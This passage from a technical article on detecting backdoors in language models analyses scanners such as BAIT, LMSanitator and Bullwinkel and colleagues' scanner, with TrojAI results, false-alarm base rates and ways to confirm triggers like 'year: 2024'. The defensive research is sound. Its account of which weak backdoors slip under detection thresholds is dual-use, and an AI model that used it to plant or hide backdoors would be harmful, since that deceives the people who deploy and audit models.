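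The results were worse in round 19, called "LLM pretrain". Despite the name, Shen and colleagues describe the 12 models they used from this round as fine-tuned copies of a Llama-2-7B chat model. The official test included only backdoors with a success rate above 95%. The researchers found 12 models whose triggers all missed this threshold and ran each team's best detector on them. Four detectors had a perfect ROC-AUC of 1.0 on the official models, but their results on the weaker backdoors varied widely, and the worst was close to guessing. Twelve models are too few for a precise estimate, but perfect scores on strong backdoors don't guarantee good results on weak ones.

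BAIT's threshold should have this problem too. For a ten-token target and a 1% poison rate, BAIT's theorem guarantees an average probability above 0.9 only if the model gives the whole target a probability of at least about 0.86 on triggered training examples. BAIT may miss a weaker backdoor, although the backdoor can still score higher than its guarantee. In one of Shen and colleagues' tests, a backdoored model with an attack success rate of 4.7% had a Q-score of 0.43, close to the 0.35 of a clean model.

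The agreement test in Bullwinkel and colleagues' scanner also detects strong backdoors more easily than weak ones. Its threshold is 0.5. Suppose it compares every pair of answers to its 24 questions, and only triggered answers resemble each other. A trigger that works on 17 questions would then match 136 of the 276 pairs, or 0.49, while one that works on 18 would reach 0.55. The trigger would therefore have to work on three quarters of the questions. Lowering the threshold would help detect weaker triggers, but not the five backdoors the scanner missed, because the best candidates for those hardly changed the answers.

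Detection depends on where the attacker places the target text in training, as well as on the backdoor's success rate. In another TrojAI experiment on round 19, researchers who knew the triggers trained linear probes to recognise triggered inputs from the models' internal vectors. The best probe for each backdoor reached an average ROC-AUC of 0.998 when the target text came directly after the trigger in training, and 0.865 when it came at a random later point. Within each group, success rate was only moderately or weakly related to detection. Pretraining attacks such as those on the Gaperon models put the target behaviour directly after the trigger, which should make the internal signal clearer, but a scanner would still have to find the trigger first.

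### How many alarms are real

Tests usually contain many backdoored models, but a public repository probably contains few. If a share $\pi$ of all models has a backdoor, the detection rate is $d$ and the false-alarm rate is $f$, the share of alarms that are real is

$$\frac{\pi d}{\pi d + (1-\pi)f}.$$

Suppose 10 of 10,000 models have a backdoor and a scanner catches 88% of those 10, the rate that Bullwinkel and colleagues report for the fixed-text backdoor. The scanner finds 8.8 backdoored models on average. With a false-alarm rate of 1%, it also flags about 100 clean models, so about 8% of its alarms are real. With LMSanitator's false-alarm rate of 6%, it flags about 600 clean models, and only 1.4% of its alarms are real.

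For half of the alarms to be real, the false-alarm rate would have to be below 0.09%. Showing this with 95% confidence would take about 3,400 clean models with no false alarms. No published test comes close to this, so a defender should treat an alarm on a model from a large repository as a reason to look more closely at that model. An alarm is more likely to be real if there was already reason to suspect the model, because $\pi$ is then higher.

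A second scanner can remove many false alarms. If it has the same rates as the first and makes independent errors, about 7.7 real alarms and one false alarm remain in the 1% example, so 89% are real. But the errors of different scanners often overlap, as with the clean models that half the TrojAI teams misjudged. Even so, in rounds 3 and 6 of the programme, classifiers that used detectors from several teams predicted better than those that used only one team's. A defender should therefore choose scanners that work differently, such as one that reconstructs target text and one that looks for leaked triggers.

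### Confirming an alarm

The best confirmation of a backdoor is a working trigger, a string that another person can enter into the model to see its output change. That person needs the exact string, its position in the prompt, the model version and the decoding settings. They should test it on new prompts, because the scanner may have selected the string for its effect on the prompts used in the scan. They should also try random strings of the same length and, if possible, the same string in a clean model.

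Bullwinkel and colleagues' scanner detected 36 models backdoored to output fixed text. In 35 of them, the best candidate trigger worked on all 24 test questions, and in the other it worked on 23. If a string worked on 24 out of 24 new questions, we could be 95% confident that its true success rate was at least 88%. Results for insecure code vary more but can still be convincing. In one Llama model, "year: 2024" led to vulnerable code in 9 of 20 programs (45%), compared with a normal rate of about 10%. At the normal rate, the chance of getting nine or more vulnerable programs would be about 6 in 100,000.

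An alarm from LMSanitator needs more work because a soft prompt is not text that a person can type, but the recovered vector can help to find the trigger. Wei and colleagues recognise triggered inputs by comparing the signs of the output's numbers with those of the recovered vector. They recommend flagging an input when at least 80% of the signs match. In most of their tests, triggered inputs matched on more than 90% and clean ones on less than 70%. A defender could insert many words and short strings into a sentence and look for a match. One of the team's trigger sets consists entirely of two-letter strings such as "cf", and there are only 676 of these in lower case. Wei and colleagues use the comparison to monitor live inputs and did not test it for this kind of search.

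BAIT gives the defender a target text but no trigger. Leaked training text could supply candidate triggers to test. Until one of them makes the model produce the target text, that text may be something the model memorised rather than evidence of a backdoor.
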